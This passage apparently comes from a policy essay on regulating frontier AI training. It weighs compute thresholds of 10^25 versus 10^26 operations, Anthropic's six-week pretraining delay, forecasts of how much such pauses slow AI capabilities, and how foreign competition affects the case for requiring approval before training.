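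The hypothetical run uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold of 10²⁶. If all four rules applied only above that threshold, none would cover the run, and the company would face only ordinary liability.

Such runs are common. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan said in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A duty that began at that figure would therefore not cover most of one leading company's new models. It might still cover the strongest, since "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, as a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted.

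Thresholds become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and would fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. The same trend weakens treaties that rely on counting chips, which was backslashN's concern.

Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, the figure the European Union already uses. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). His claim is hard to check because developers usually keep their training figures secret. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors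 because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently.

David Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden small developers and help rich ones. He puts the leading models at about 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His worry is reasonable if the threshold is the only test. A legislature could avoid most of the problem by also exempting companies below a set revenue, as California does for its main duties. IT之家 describes Anthropic's proposal as covering large developers.

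The duty would ideally depend on what a model can do, which a regulator can measure only once there is a model to test. A rule about release can use such measurements, but a rule about training has to use computation, spending or forecasts to decide which runs it covers. It will therefore sometimes cover harmless runs and miss dangerous ones.

### A six-week delay

Anthropic recently applied something like the strictest rule to itself. It decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, and delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement, which says that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic both set the standard and judged whether it had met it, so the delay shows that a leading developer can postpone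 a training run but does not show how an outside authority would decide.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's research continued during the delay, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

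They expect more from restricting how a company uses a finished model. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to help develop stronger ones. Lifland's median estimate is that keeping this up while AI took over AI research would delay AI's ability to do all of that research by about two weeks, and its ability to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, the estimated delays are about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these figures are very uncertain.

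If they are roughly right, a short halt to one run harms society less than the length of the halt suggests, but it also gains less time. Anthropic's six weeks are worthwhile mainly if the company uses them to protect its weights and train the model more carefully. People who want to require approval before training in order to slow AI down would also need to restrict research, as the draft treaty does.

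### Rivals abroad

A foreign competitor changes the comparison under each rule. Liability gives a developer little reason to be careful if American courts can't reach any of its assets. An agency can keep a foreign company's service off the American market, but it can do little about weights that anyone can download. Foreign competition matters most when developers need approval before training, because that rule can hold up a run the longest.

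Amodei opposes pausing AI development partly for this reason, saying that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Unlike Amodei, they support a halt, but they conclude that it has to be international.

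The lead may last longer than these figures suggest, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to imitate and fewer methods to steal. Suppose a competitor is six months behind and the American company stops for nine months. At its normal speed, the competitor ends up three months ahead. At half that speed, it makes four and a half months of progress and remains a month and a half behind. But it might keep its normal speed until it catches up, because it can copy what the Americans have already done, and slow down only when it has to make new advances itself.

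Whether losing the lead matters depends on which version of the story is true. If the model is safe, a long halt lets someone else take the lead and prevents no harm. If the model is dangerous because this company was careless, halting its training run removes the danger even if others continue. If any company using current methods would produce the same dangerous model, halting one of them only postpones the disaster, unless someone uses the time to find a safer method or persuade other countries to stop. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research now and try to negotiate an agreement with China and, if the talks fail, to resume as slowly as it can without falling behind.

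A two-month wait for approval in August would use up a third of a six-month lead. A requirement to show safety before training could use up all of it, so the case for that rule is much stronger if other countries adopt it too.
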